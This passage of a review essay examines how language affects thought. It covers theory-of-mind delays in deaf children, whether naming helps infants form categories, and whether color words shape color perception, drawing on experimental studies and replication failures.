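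The weakness of this evidence is that the grammar test looks a lot like a false-belief task. In both, a child who knows the truth has to report something false that another person said or thought. A Dutch study avoided this problem by leaving the truth unknown and found no link between the grammar and understanding false beliefs, but an English study that also avoided it did find a link. Across 18 studies that compared this kind of grammar with general language skill, 10 favored general language. Most of those 10 tested children who spoke Cantonese or Korean, in which a verb alone can mark a belief as false. P.H., the patient with aphasia described in the first section, could still reason about false beliefs after losing the ability to understand such sentences, so people need this grammar at most while they are learning to reason about false beliefs.

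Mental-state vocabulary is the natural explanation for the first cohort's results in Managua. Hearing a word like "think" may prompt a child to work out what it refers to, just as she can tell from the word "five" that there is something to learn about sets of that size. Children whose mothers use more words like "think", "know" and "hope" also tend to do better later on theory-of-mind tests.

Training experiments suggest that neither mental-state words nor sentential complements are indispensable for understanding false beliefs. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Lohmann and Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children talked with an adult about deceptive objects from different points of view, without using any mental-state words. Others practiced sentential complements without the objects. Both groups improved on false-belief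 tasks. Children who handled the deceptive objects without any talk did not improve, so seeing that appearances can mislead was not enough.

This fits the broader idea that children learn about minds by talking about them, since ordinary conversation provides the words, the grammar and the disagreements together. In the preschool study, researchers randomly assigned preschools to a richer curriculum or their usual one. The richer curriculum included many books and activities about emotions, and children who received it answered an average of 9.3 of 14 false-belief questions correctly at the end of the year, compared with 7.6 for the others. However, the curriculum also taught reading and mathematics, so the talk about feelings may not explain the whole difference.

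Experience with signing and experience with speech seem to have similar benefits. Yu, Stanzione and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational--Communicative Experience and Theory of Mind*, tested 210 deaf and hard-of-hearing children aged five to nine. Among those learning only spoken English, children who had used modern hearing devices for longer had a better theory of mind. Among those learning only sign, children with a deaf parent who signed did better. Among those learning both, both kinds of experience were linked to a better theory of mind. In all three groups, the children's language competence statistically accounted for the link, which suggests that experience helps by improving their language. *Theory-of-Mind Development in Young Deaf Children With Early Hearing Provisions*, a study of 84 younger children, also linked theory of mind to accumulated hearing experience.

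Meristo and Surian raise the possibility that some causes of deafness also affect other parts of the brain, which could delay theory of mind regardless of a child's experience. Among children born blind, those whose blindness came from neural damage were slow to develop theory of mind, while those with damage only to the eyeball were not. No study has separated these possibilities in deaf children, and native signers may be deaf for different reasons than late signers. But such brain differences can't easily explain why Nicaraguan signers improved as adults, or why native signers would do worse at one kind of school than another.

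### Do infants already understand false beliefs?

Conversation can't create the concept of false belief if infants have it before they can talk. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds passed a nonverbal false-belief task. *Children's first and second-order false-belief reasoning* (2014) contrasts this result with the much later age at which children pass verbal tasks. In studies like this, infants look longer when someone goes straight to an object that was moved without her seeing, as though they expected her to make a mistake. In other studies, toddlers look in advance toward the place where a mistaken person should go.

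If these infants really attribute false beliefs, then the change at age four is in children's ability to answer questions. But infants might succeed with a simpler rule, such as that people go to where they last saw something. The findings are also in doubt. De Villiers and de Villiers report that many laboratories have failed to replicate them, and that other failures were probably never published. Defenders of the infant studies have replied that some replications changed the methods in important ways, and some newer experiments are hard to explain by simple rules. The infant evidence is extensive enough to take seriously, but it is not yet reliable enough to show that the concept comes before language.

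Meristo and colleagues used the same method with ten deaf toddlers from hearing families and ten hearing toddlers, all about two years old. The children watched a cartoon in which a cat chases a mouse through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then, while the cat is away, moves to the other. When the cat enters the tunnel, where the child looks indicates which exit she expects the cat to use. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse, but none of the deaf toddlers did. When the cat knew where the mouse was, eight in each group looked at the correct exit.

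Two-year-olds don't yet understand sentences like "the cat thinks that the mouse is in the left box", so if this result holds up, a lack of that grammar can't have held the deaf toddlers back. Something earlier in communication would have to matter, perhaps the way parents and infants share attention and comment on what they see.

It is worth waiting for more evidence, because all the eye-tracking studies of deaf children come from the same research group, and a perfect split between ten children and ten others is remarkable in a field where other laboratories often find no effect. The hearing toddlers also did better when the cat was mistaken than when it was right, which is odd. In a later study, eight children with cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly) did no better than chance on the cartoon but better than chance on the standard spoken task. We would expect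 the reverse if the cartoon measured an early ability that spoken tasks hide. However, nine native signers did about as well on the cartoon as hearing children, which fits the pattern from the spoken and signed tasks.

### A missing concept, a delay or trouble using it?

The evidence suggests that most deaf children with hearing parents come to understand false beliefs late. Russell, Hosie and colleagues gave a false-belief test to deaf children aged 4 to 16 (*The development of theory of mind in deaf children*), and those aged 13 to 16 were significantly more likely to pass than the younger ones. In a Polish study of 270 deaf children, the share who could work out what one character believed about another character's belief rose from 38% to 63% between ages 7.5 and 9.5. Among hearing children it rose from 57% to 81%, so the deaf children improved about as much but didn't catch up. The test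 relied on difficult written language, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Teaching can shorten the delay. In one experiment, deaf children aged 5 to 13 spent six weeks learning to use thought bubbles to show what people think. Their average score on three false-belief questions rose from 1.15 to 2.08, while children without the training hardly improved. Children who gain this much in six weeks may already have been close to having the concept, or they may have learned a trick for answering such questions.

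Some children who fail probably have some grasp of the concept but have trouble using it. Peterson and Henry Wellman found that late signers aged 5 to 12 who failed the standard tasks could still give good explanations when they saw someone act on a false belief. If you can say that a boy looked under the bed because he thought his toy was there, you have at least some idea of false belief. Predicting the mistake is harder, because nothing has yet happened to suggest that anyone is wrong.

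The philosopher Endre Begby goes further in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (2023), arguing that these tests give no decisive reason to think that deaf people who got language late have a special problem with social understanding. He says we should weigh the scores against what the same people manage in everyday life, and that claims of a serious impairment risk stigmatizing them. The everyday evidence partly supports him. Morgan and Kegl, who had lived alongside their participants for long periods, saw those who failed and those who passed talking to each other daily about their beliefs and wishes. The field also relies heavily on false-belief tests. According to a systematic review, *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2025), researchers have studied false belief more than any other part of theory of mind, and know less about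 how deaf people understand intention or irony.

But a person who seldom considered that others might be mistaken could still hold a job and get on well with the neighbors, because most people's beliefs are true most of the time and friends can fill in what the person misses. Begby is right that the scores don't show a general social impairment, but they do show a specific difficulty that appears in several countries and on tasks that use almost no language.

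The evidence that people can lack the concept of false belief is strongest for homesigners, who have had decades to learn from watching people but still predicted that a newcomer would know what he couldn't have known. But it doesn't settle whether they lack the concept or rarely think to apply it. Gagne and Coppola suggest tracking homesigners' eyes while they watch someone who is mistaken. Researchers could also show them someone trying to light a candle with a box of keys and ask, in gesture, why he did it. If they could explain the mistake after seeing it, as late signers can, they would have the concept and need practice using it.

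## Do words help infants form categories?

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers study their categories by measuring where they look. In the usual design, called familiarization, an infant sees about eight members of one category, such as dinosaurs, one at a time. She then sees two new pictures side by side, one of another dinosaur and one of something outside the category, such as a fish. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so if she looks longer at the fish, she has probably grouped the new dinosaur with the others. To test whether words matter, researchers play a phrase like "Look at the toma!" with each of the earlier pictures for some infants, and tones or nothing for others. They show the final pair in silence.

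Infants often form categories without hearing any words. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* (Westermann and Mareschal, 2014) describes a study in which infants of three to four months saw pictures of cats and then looked longer at dogs, horses and people than at new cats. Infants as young as two months can form narrow categories, such as chairs, and broad ones, such as furniture. So to show that words help, researchers must find that infants form a category better when they hear a name than when they don't.

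Long looks are also hard to interpret. The meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) found that perceptual and conceptual novelty each affect how long infants look. An infant might therefore look longer at the fish because it looks different, without thinking of it as a different kind of thing.

### Names, tones and silence

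In 1995, Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow familiarized infants of 12 to 13 months with sets of toys. Some infants heard a name ("Look, an avi!") and others heard only "Look what's here!" According to the summary in Althaus and Mareschal's *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* (2014), the name made no difference with narrow categories, such as cows as opposed to dinosaurs, because infants formed the category anyway. With broad categories, such as animals as opposed to vehicles, only infants who heard the name reliably preferred a toy from outside the category. Waxman and Markow called words "invitations to form categories", meaning that a shared name prompts infants to look for what the objects have in common. In Waxman and Braun's *Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories*, 12-month-olds formed a category when all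 the objects had the same name, but not when the names varied.

Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2010), in *Categorization in 3- and 4-month-old infants*, tested 46 infants with dinosaurs and fish. Those who heard a naming phrase formed the category, and those who heard tones did not. Deneault, in *The Language Advantage*, a student poster, reports conflicting results. Four-month-olds showed no preference, but six-month-olds looked longer at the *familiar* kind of object, which Deneault also counts as forming a category. That interpretation is reasonable, but counting a preference in either direction as success makes researchers more likely to find one by chance.

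The calls of other primates also help three- and four-month-olds form categories, as the same team found in *Nonhuman primate vocalizations support categorization in very young human infants*. By six months those calls no longer help, but speech still does. Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of label-induced categories*, add that beeps can help somewhat older infants if they have first seen one adult reply to another in beeps. Infants may therefore respond to whatever they take to be communication. But according to *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants*, there is evidence that music helps 14- to 15-month-olds as speech does, and nobody in that experiment used music to communicate.

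Many of these studies compared names with tones or with other phrases, but not with silence. Christopher Robinson and Vladimir Sloutsky included silence when they tested 162 infants aged 8 and 12 months. *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization* (Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues, 2024) reports that these infants formed categories best when they heard nothing. Infants who heard names did better than those who heard unfamiliar sounds. Names may therefore have an advantage over tones partly because tones are distracting.

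### Names that change the number of categories

Hearing a name could improve infants' scores just by keeping them interested, without changing how they group things. Plunkett, Hu and Cohen (2008), in *Labels can override perceptual categories in early infancy*, avoided this problem by testing how many categories ten-month-olds formed. They used cartoon animals that varied in their necks, legs, ears and tails. The features varied freely in one set, but in the other they went together, so the animals fell into two clusters.

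The test pair was the average of all the animals and an animal typical of one cluster. An infant who has formed one big category finds the average familiar, so she looks longer at the other animal. If she has formed two categories, the average falls in the gap between them and looks new to her. *The Impact of Labels on Visual Categorisation* (Gliozzi, Mayor and colleagues, 2008) gives the results for the five groups of 24 infants each.

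| Animals | Words the infants heard | Share of looking time spent on the average animal | Categories formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features vary freely | None | 44.2% | One |
| Two clusters | None | 56.1% | Two |
| Two clusters | A different word for each cluster | 55.1% | Two |
| Two clusters | Two words assigned at random | 50.3% | None |
| Two clusters | One word for all | 45.8% | One |

Infants separated the two groups of animals in silence, and hearing a different name for each group did not help them further. But hearing a single name for all the animals led infants to merge the groups. These are group averages, and individual infants varied a lot. If the scores in the last row follow a bell curve, about three in ten of those infants looked longer at the average animal, as though they had formed two categories.

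Althaus and Westermann (2016), in *Labels constructively shape object categories in 10-month-old infants*, suggest a less interesting explanation. Infants can't detect which features go together until some time between 4 and 10 months. A single name that conflicts with the two clusters may overload ten-month-olds so that they miss the pattern, as younger infants would.

Althaus and Westermann therefore tested whether names could make infants split a category, which requires them to notice more detail. They morphed one cartoon animal into another in 18 small steps and showed infants eight of the resulting images. Infants who saw the images in silence, or heard one name for all of them, formed one category. Infants formed two categories when the images nearer one end were called "geepee" and those nearer the other end were called "boota". Infants who heard two nonlinguistic sounds instead of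 the names formed only one. The study included only 80 infants, but it is the best evidence that words can change an infant's categories, because the silent group shows how infants categorize the images without names.

### Three accounts of how names work

If a shared name prompts infants to look for what objects have in common, infants who hear it should pay more attention to the parts the objects share. The name should help most when those parts are hard to notice. Giving each object its own name should instead draw attention to their differences, and this prediction has some support. In Northwestern University's *Naming guides how 12-month-old infants encode and remember objects* (2020), 12-month-olds remembered what was distinctive about each object when each had a unique name.

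Sloutsky and others argue that to an infant, a name is just one more feature of the object, like its color. On this account, the difference between two objects could be

distance² = (difference in appearance)² + (difference in name)²

Gliozzi and colleagues built a small neural network in which two animals are further apart if they have different names than if they share one. Each unit in the network stores eight numbers, four for appearance and four for the name, and the unit closest to each new animal shifts toward it. If every animal has the same name, the unit that shifted for the first animal is likely to be the closest to the next one too, and it ends up near the average of them all. The network reproduced all five of Plunkett's results, although nothing in it represents the idea that words stand for kinds of things. If infants learn in the same way, any equally regular signal should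 work as well as a name, provided that they notice it.

In Robinson and Sloutsky's interference account, sounds compete with pictures for an infant's limited attention, and familiar sounds such as speech compete less. If so, infants should form categories at least as well in silence as with names. This could explain why names sometimes seem to help only in comparison with tones, but not easily why two names led infants to draw a distinction they didn't draw in silence.

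Eye tracking should show whether names direct infants' attention to shared parts, but the results are mixed. Althaus and Mareschal showed infants made-up objects called Timbos, each with a ball that was almost the same every time and two other parts that varied. The 12-month-olds formed the category whether they heard "Look at the Timbo!" or "Look at this!", so they didn't need a name. Only those who heard the name were quick to look at the ball, but they did this in the first second of each trial, just before they heard "Timbo". If the effect is real, hearing the name on earlier trials must have changed what infants looked for on the next one.

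In *Categorization in infancy*, Althaus and Plunkett (2015) did not find this early effect when they tested 58 more 12-month-olds with objects made from a leaf and a shell. Infants learned the category with or without the name, and both groups spent about a third of their time looking at the leaf, the part that hardly varied. But attention to the leaf was linked to test performance only among infants who heard the name, so the name seems to have changed how infants learned more than whether they learned.

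### Words against arbitrary actions

Bothe and colleagues tested the prediction that any regular signal should help infants form categories. They showed 90 infants, aged 10 to 14 months, videos of eight soft toys of similar shape. A third of the infants heard a made-up word with each toy, a third saw a hand turn each toy upside down or rotate it, and a third got both.

The researchers calculated a Bayes factor for each group, which here is how many times more probable the infants' looks are if they had a preference at the test than if they had none. It was 0.28 for actions and 0.20 for words and actions together, which is moderate evidence that these infants had no preference. For words it was 1.09, which is almost no evidence either way. After 21 infants in the word group, it had been 0.30, low enough under the researchers' rule to stop and conclude that words hadn't helped, but they continued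 testing to guard against a false negative.

A second analysis gave more support to the idea that words help. Infants in the word group looked at the outsider more than expected by chance, and the other two groups didn't. But the difference between the word and action groups was not statistically reliable. The study also had no silent group, so even if the difference is real, the actions may have distracted infants from toys they would otherwise have grouped. Bothe and colleagues themselves call the evidence for a word advantage weak.

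Movements closely tied to an object can help infants form categories better than words do. In one study that Bothe and colleagues describe, 14-month-olds could pick out a new member of a category when they saw its characteristic action, but not when they heard its name. By 18 months, infants could use either cue.

### Objects with nothing in common

In all these experiments, the objects in a category looked alike to some degree. Pomiechowska and colleagues tested whether a shared name could lead infants to group objects that didn't look alike. An experimenter showed nine-month-olds six unfamiliar objects for a minute each. She called three of them *tacok* and the other three *bitye*, and the researchers varied which objects shared a name from one infant to the next.

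The infants then watched pictures of four of the objects, three of which shared a name, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). Each object appeared equally often, but an infant who had grouped them by name would see one kind only a quarter of the time. Brains tend to respond more strongly to rare things.

The infants' brains responded more strongly to the object with the rarer name. One brain rhythm dropped more for that object, mainly over the left side of the head, in 12 of 14 infants and then in 18 of 20 in a replication. The researchers excluded 30 other infants, mostly because they cried or produced too few usable recordings, which is normal for infant EEG. The researchers had not predicted where on the head the effect would appear, so the replication matters a lot. The P300, another brain response they had expected, did not appear.

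The order of training is a bigger problem. The experimenter presented all three objects that shared one name, then the three that shared the other. Infants could have grouped the objects by when they saw them, and no infants saw the same sequence without names. Fifteen adults showed a similar brain response after learning the names in random order, so order can't explain their result, but they had corrective feedback and needed 3.6 rounds of training on average. The infant result is promising, but it needs another replication that mixes the two names.

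Even if the infants did use the names, it is unclear how. Pomiechowska and colleagues suggest that an infant creates a mental symbol for "tacok" and links objects to it. But they acknowledge that sharing a name may instead have made the objects seem more alike, which is closer to the idea that a name is one more feature of an object.

### Adults who already know the answer

To show that names themselves speed up learning, an experiment has to use names that give the learner no extra information. In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) had adults learn which cartoon aliens to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, participants found out whether they were right, and some then also saw or heard a nonsense name for that type of alien. The name was redundant because they already had the answer. Participants who got names still learned faster than those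 who didn't, and learning a nonverbal association instead did not help.

Psychologists have often cited this result as evidence that names help people learn a concept sooner. But when Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) repeated the second experiment online in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, people who received names did not learn the categories faster. One failed replication doesn't show that the original result was a fluke, and people may pay less attention online. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computer model in which names speed up learning if the category has the structure that people expect of named things, and slow it down otherwise. That could explain why names help with some categories and not others, but not why they didn't help in a repeat of the original experiment.

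Names may have another benefit that learning speed doesn't measure. *Mind Melds*, a study of adults, found that hearing names for two categories made different people's representations of them more alike. Even if people can each learn a category without a name, they may still need one to form the same category as each other.

### Which categories need a name?

Infants don't need names to group things that look alike. They can also form broader categories, such as animals, without names, though a name may help when the particular examples look very different. In another study that Bothe and colleagues describe, nine-month-olds grouped horses or airplanes whether they heard names, other sounds or nothing, but grouped animals or vehicles only when they heard a name. However, much younger infants have grouped pictures of animals in silence. Westermann and Mareschal add that toddlers of 12 to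 20 months, given a mixture of toys, tend to touch several from the same broad category in a row.

Names seem most useful when a category's members share one feature and otherwise differ. Barnhart, Rivera and Robinson (2018), in *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults*, showed 15 eight-year-olds and 24 adults invented creatures that had, for example, only a fin in common. When the creatures shared a name, participants looked at the common feature more and more. Infants can also find such a feature by seeing what it does. Eleven-month-olds grouped objects that shared only one part after watching an experimenter use each object to release a colored band, but not without the demonstration.

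The categories most likely to require a name are therefore arbitrary ones like *tacok*, whose members don't look alike or share a use. Infants can't discover such a category by inspecting the objects, so somebody has to indicate which ones belong together. Infants may not need to hear the name every time. Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples to spark the acquisition of object categories* reports that a few named examples can be enough to start a category. It is also unclear whether the signal has to be a word. Researchers could test this by showing infants that people use beeps to communicate, then using beeps to teach them the same arbitrary groups.

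## Do color words create color categories?

Infants can tell dinosaurs from fish because the two look different, but nothing in the spectrum marks where green stops and blue begins, so languages may seem to set that boundary. This idea contains three separate claims: that languages divide colors differently, that people have no color categories until they learn color words, and that the words change what people see.

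### How languages divide colors

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic color terms of 98 languages. A basic color term is a common single word that applies to all sorts of things and doesn't name a kind of another color. "Red" is a basic color term, but "scarlet" isn't, because it is a kind of red, and neither is "blond", because it applies mainly to hair. The languages had between two and eleven such terms and seemed to add them in a partly fixed order, so a language with a word for blue would also have one for red. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw on the same eleven categories and differ in how many they name. However, they interviewed speakers of only 20 of the languages, and most of these people lived around San Francisco and also spoke English.

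In later fieldwork, researchers studied speakers of Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, and Himba, in Namibia, which each have five basic color terms. Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue, but it has one that runs through the yellowish greens. In a common memory test, people see a color briefly and then have to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better when one color in the pair is green and the other blue than when both are green or both blue. Berinmo speakers do better when the pair crosses a Berinmo boundary, but not when it crosses an English one. *Language and Color Perception* adds that Himba speakers differ from Berinmo speakers too, although the two languages have broadly similar categories. These results are hard to explain if everyone has the same eleven underlying color categories.

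Languages still don't divide colors just anyhow. A language with few color words is easy to learn but leaves listeners guessing, while one with many is precise but takes more effort. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, express this trade-off with a formula from information theory. The best way of naming colors is the one that gives the lowest value of

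I(M;W) − β × I(W;Y)

M is the speaker's impression of a color, which is slightly blurred because nobody can distinguish very similar shades perfectly. W is the word the speaker chooses, and Y is the color itself. The first term, complexity, measures how much information about the impression goes into the word. The second, accuracy, measures how much the word tells a listener about the color. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The number β sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity.

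In a simple example, people talk about blue half the time, red a quarter of the time, and yellow a quarter of the time. They never confuse blue with the others, but there is an 11% chance that something they see as red is really yellow, or the reverse. If they have two words, "warm" and "cool", they use each half the time, so complexity is 1 bit. Accuracy is also 1 bit, because the listener always learns whether the color is blue. If they replace "warm" with "red" and "yellow", complexity rises to 1.5 bits, but accuracy rises only to 1.25 bits, because speakers sometimes mix up red and yellow.

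The third word adds half a bit of complexity and a quarter of a bit of accuracy, so it is worth having only if β is above 2. When β is 1.5, two words score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and three words score 1.5 − 1.875 = −0.375, so two words are better because their score is lower. When β is 3, the scores are −2 and −2.25, so three words are better.

The split between warm and cool colors seems to be natural. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* (Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues, 2011) reports that color categories across languages tend not to cross the border between warm and cool. The border roughly separates colors by whether they stimulate the eye's long-wavelength or medium-wavelength cones relatively more.

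Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to American English and to the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies named 330 color chips. On average, languages fell short of the ideal by only 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 when the researchers measured complexity by counting color terms. The ideal systems also looked much like the real ones, and small changes in β made new categories appear. The researchers used the naming data to estimate how often people need to refer to each color, which the formula requires. To guard against circularity, they tested the formula on languages they had left out of the estimate.

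Efficiency alone can't explain how languages name colors. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial naming systems with complexity in the range of real languages (0.84 to 2.65 bits). These systems tended to be more efficient than the real ones, yet 38% of them did not closely resemble any language in the survey.

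Carlsson and colleagues then had pairs of neural networks play a game in which one named a color and the other guessed the color. Each new pair first learned from the previous speaker's examples. After up to 250 generations, the networks had developed efficient naming systems that tended to resemble human ones. Even with 100 words available, their systems were no more complex than those of real languages. Learning alone and communication alone produced this result less clearly. This fits the findings of Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*. Their networks communicated without passing words on to new learners and developed efficient systems, but Carlsson and colleagues note that the categories were not always like human ones.

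Languages divide colors differently, within limits that probably come from color vision, the need to communicate and the need for new speakers to learn the words. None of this requires people to be born with the categories.

### Infants and monkeys

Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, looked for color categories in infants four to six months old, who were too young to know color words. They tested 179 infants with 14 hues (Medical Xpress, 2017). The researchers familiarized each infant with one hue, then showed a new one, and tested separate groups on 13 pairs of hues (*Infants look longer at colours that adults like*).

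The infants seemed to divide the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These categories centered on hues that are central to color words in many languages. The category boundaries lined up with the way cells between the eye and the brain compare signals from different types of cone. With about 14 infants per pair, the exact boundaries are uncertain, but the study is good evidence that some color categories come before color words.

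Evidence that infants have color categories does not show that people are born with them. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, point out that infants several months old have already been exposed to a lot of their culture. They have lived among toys and clothes in colors that adults chose, and have heard a great deal of speech. Testing newborns wouldn't settle the matter, since they might fail only because they see color so poorly.

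Garside and colleagues tested four macaque monkeys, whose color vision is almost identical to ours. A monkey saw a colored disc, waited less than a second, and then chose one of four discs by looking at it. It got a reward only if it chose the exact match. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 hues.

The monkeys' mistakes should reveal any color categories they had. If a monkey has a category centered on teal, it should tend to mistake nearby colors for ones closer to teal. On average, the monkeys' choices did lean toward teal and peach. But this could also happen if hues in those regions looked more alike to the monkeys than other hues did, even though a standard formula spaced them all evenly.

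To decide between these explanations, Garside and colleagues compared mistakes in both directions. If teal were the center of a category, a monkey should mistake a greener color for teal more often than it mistakes teal for the greener color. If the two colors looked too similar because the hues were unevenly spaced, it should make both mistakes equally often. The results fitted the second explanation better, so the researchers concluded that the monkeys had no shared color categories.

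One monkey did make lopsided mistakes around pea green. The researchers interpret this as a category unique to that monkey, and as evidence that an animal can form a color category without language. But uneven spacing explained this monkey's mistakes as a whole better than categories did, so the claim depends on the mistakes around pea green. The monkey also had a small injury to its visual cortex, though the researchers showed it the colors only in the unaffected half of its visual field.

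When Garside and colleagues reanalyzed data from people doing a similar task, they found signs of four shared categories: pink, orange, green and blue. Uneven spacing could not fully explain these categories. The researchers suggest that language gives people shared categories.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the monkeys spent thousands of trials earning rewards for exact matches and the people did not. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) note that training often weakens or removes category effects in people. It might have done the same in the monkeys, though their pea-green bias remained after training. Monkeys also differ from people in ways other than language.

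The infant and monkey results could both be right. Early vision may make some changes of hue more noticeable than others, which could make infants look longer at a new color even if they lack the kind of categories that Garside and colleagues were looking for. *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (Kuriki, Yang and colleagues, 2016), a brain-imaging study of infants aged five to seven months, has the same problem. The infants' brains responded more when a color alternated between green and blue than between two greens. The researchers used a standard formula to make the two differences equal, but Aizenman and colleagues report that category effects at the green-blue border often disappear when researchers match colors by how well people can tell them apart.

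Words are therefore unlikely to be what first makes green and blue look different, but they may still be the reason a whole community puts the boundary in the same place.

### Russian blues

The memory experiments with English and Berinmo speakers don't show that words affect what people see, because participants may remember a color both as an image and as a name, an objection Steven Pinker raised in *The Language Instinct* (1994). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tried to meet this objection by keeping all the colors in view.

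Russian has no single basic word for blue, so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In one study, 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers saw three blue squares at a time and picked which of the bottom two matched the one on top. In some trials, they also had to remember an eight-digit number or a pattern of shaded squares. The table shows how long they took, in milliseconds, when the blues were hard to tell apart. For English speakers, the boundary is where they divided light blue from dark blue, which was almost exactly where Russian speakers divided *goluboy* from *siniy*.

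| What participants had to remember | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different names. Remembering a pattern made little difference to this advantage, but remembering digits removed it, even though the two memory tasks were equally difficult. The digits should not have removed the advantage if Russian had permanently sharpened its speakers' vision at this boundary. Winawer and colleagues conclude that people use the names while deciding, but the results don't show whether the names affect vision itself or a later stage.

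With nothing to remember, Russian speakers were less accurate when the similar blues had different names (87%) than when they had the same name (93%), so they may have been faster with different names partly because they were less careful. The researchers' further analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the language effect, but the lower accuracy makes the result less clear.

### Greek blues and the early brain response

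To find out whether words affect early vision, Guillaume Thierry and colleagues (2009) recorded brain activity with EEG. Greek, like Russian, has separate basic words for light blue (*ghalazio*) and dark blue (*ble*). Greek and English speakers watched circles and pressed a button when a square appeared, so they had no reason to attend to color. Most circles were one shade, such as light blue, but occasionally one was dark blue.

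The EEG often shows a small extra dip, called the visual mismatch negativity, about 150 to 240 milliseconds after a rare color appears. Many researchers take it as a sign that the brain has automatically detected a change. In Greek speakers, the dip was larger for changes between blues than between greens, but English speakers showed no such difference. This result became some of the best evidence that language affects perception before attention is involved. However, *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* describes an objection that the two groups may not have paid equal attention.

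In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (2026), Martinovic, Delov and colleagues tested this result in three EEG experiments. In the first, 27 Russian speakers saw the same blues and greens that the Greek speakers had seen. Their brains responded no more strongly to changes between blues than to changes between greens, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

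In the second experiment, 36 people in Edinburgh saw light and dark versions of blue, green, red and yellow. English has different basic words for light and dark red (pink and red) and for light and dark yellow (yellow and brown), but not for light and dark blue or green. The colors with different names still produced no larger response than those that shared a name. However, participants did not always use the expected names. Only 31% called the dark yellow "brown", and as many called it "green".

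The third experiment avoided this problem by using red and green. In 25 people, changing a circle from one color to the other did not reliably produce the response unless lightness changed too. Martinovic and colleagues conclude that the response reflects the circle's contrast with the background. The brain adapts to the contrast of a circle that keeps appearing and responds less to it. It then responds more strongly to a rare circle with a different contrast, whatever that circle's color is called.

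Contrast alone can't explain why Greek speakers differed from English speakers, since both groups saw the same colors. Martinovic and colleagues think the original result was probably unreliable, because the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been almost zero. However, they tested Russian speakers, not Greek speakers, and only 32% of a separate group of Russians called the light blue just *goluboj*, although another 42% used related words. Even so, a brain response that doesn't reliably distinguish red from green is poor evidence about color categories.

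### What language effects remain?

The new EEG results are compatible with the Russian blues experiment. Participants in that study took about a second to answer, which left enough time for words to affect attention or the decision after the early brain response. Martinovic and colleagues think people use color categories when the task calls for them, for example when comparing a color with one they remember.

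The effect may also depend on which words people are holding in memory. *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language* (Sun, Gao and Zhang, 2019) found a category advantage in a tracking task. Remembering eight digits had no effect on the advantage, but remembering color words reduced it. The Russian speakers' advantage, by contrast, disappeared when they had to remember digits, so researchers don't yet know what kind of distraction blocks the effect.

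The size of the color difference may also matter. Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, note that earlier studies found no category effects for differences people can barely see. In their experiment, seven people judged which of two pairs of colors differed more. Large differences tended to seem bigger at four of six category boundaries, and this effect was less noticeable for small differences. Winawer and colleagues found the opposite pattern, an advantage only for similar blues. But their participants had to find an exact match, which is quick and easy when the other color is very different. It is harder to judge which of two large differences is larger, and a name may help people decide.

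Category boundaries can also move within a single experiment. Aizenman and colleagues had 20 people play a virtual-reality game in which they hit each approaching cube with whichever of two colored sabers matched it better. When the researchers made all the colors bluer, the point where players switched from the green saber to the blue one moved partway toward blue. A boundary fixed by the words "green" and "blue" should not have moved. But the sabers changed color too, so players may have been comparing shades without thinking about the names.

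### A simulation of how labels could work

*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the effect of color words. The researchers simulated 12 brain areas that handle vision, movement and language, with connections based on anatomy. The network first learned two shades of blue, two shades of green and some word sounds, all separately. The researchers then made two copies. The "English" copy learned one label for both blues, while the "Russian" copy learned a different label for each. Both learned one label for the greens.

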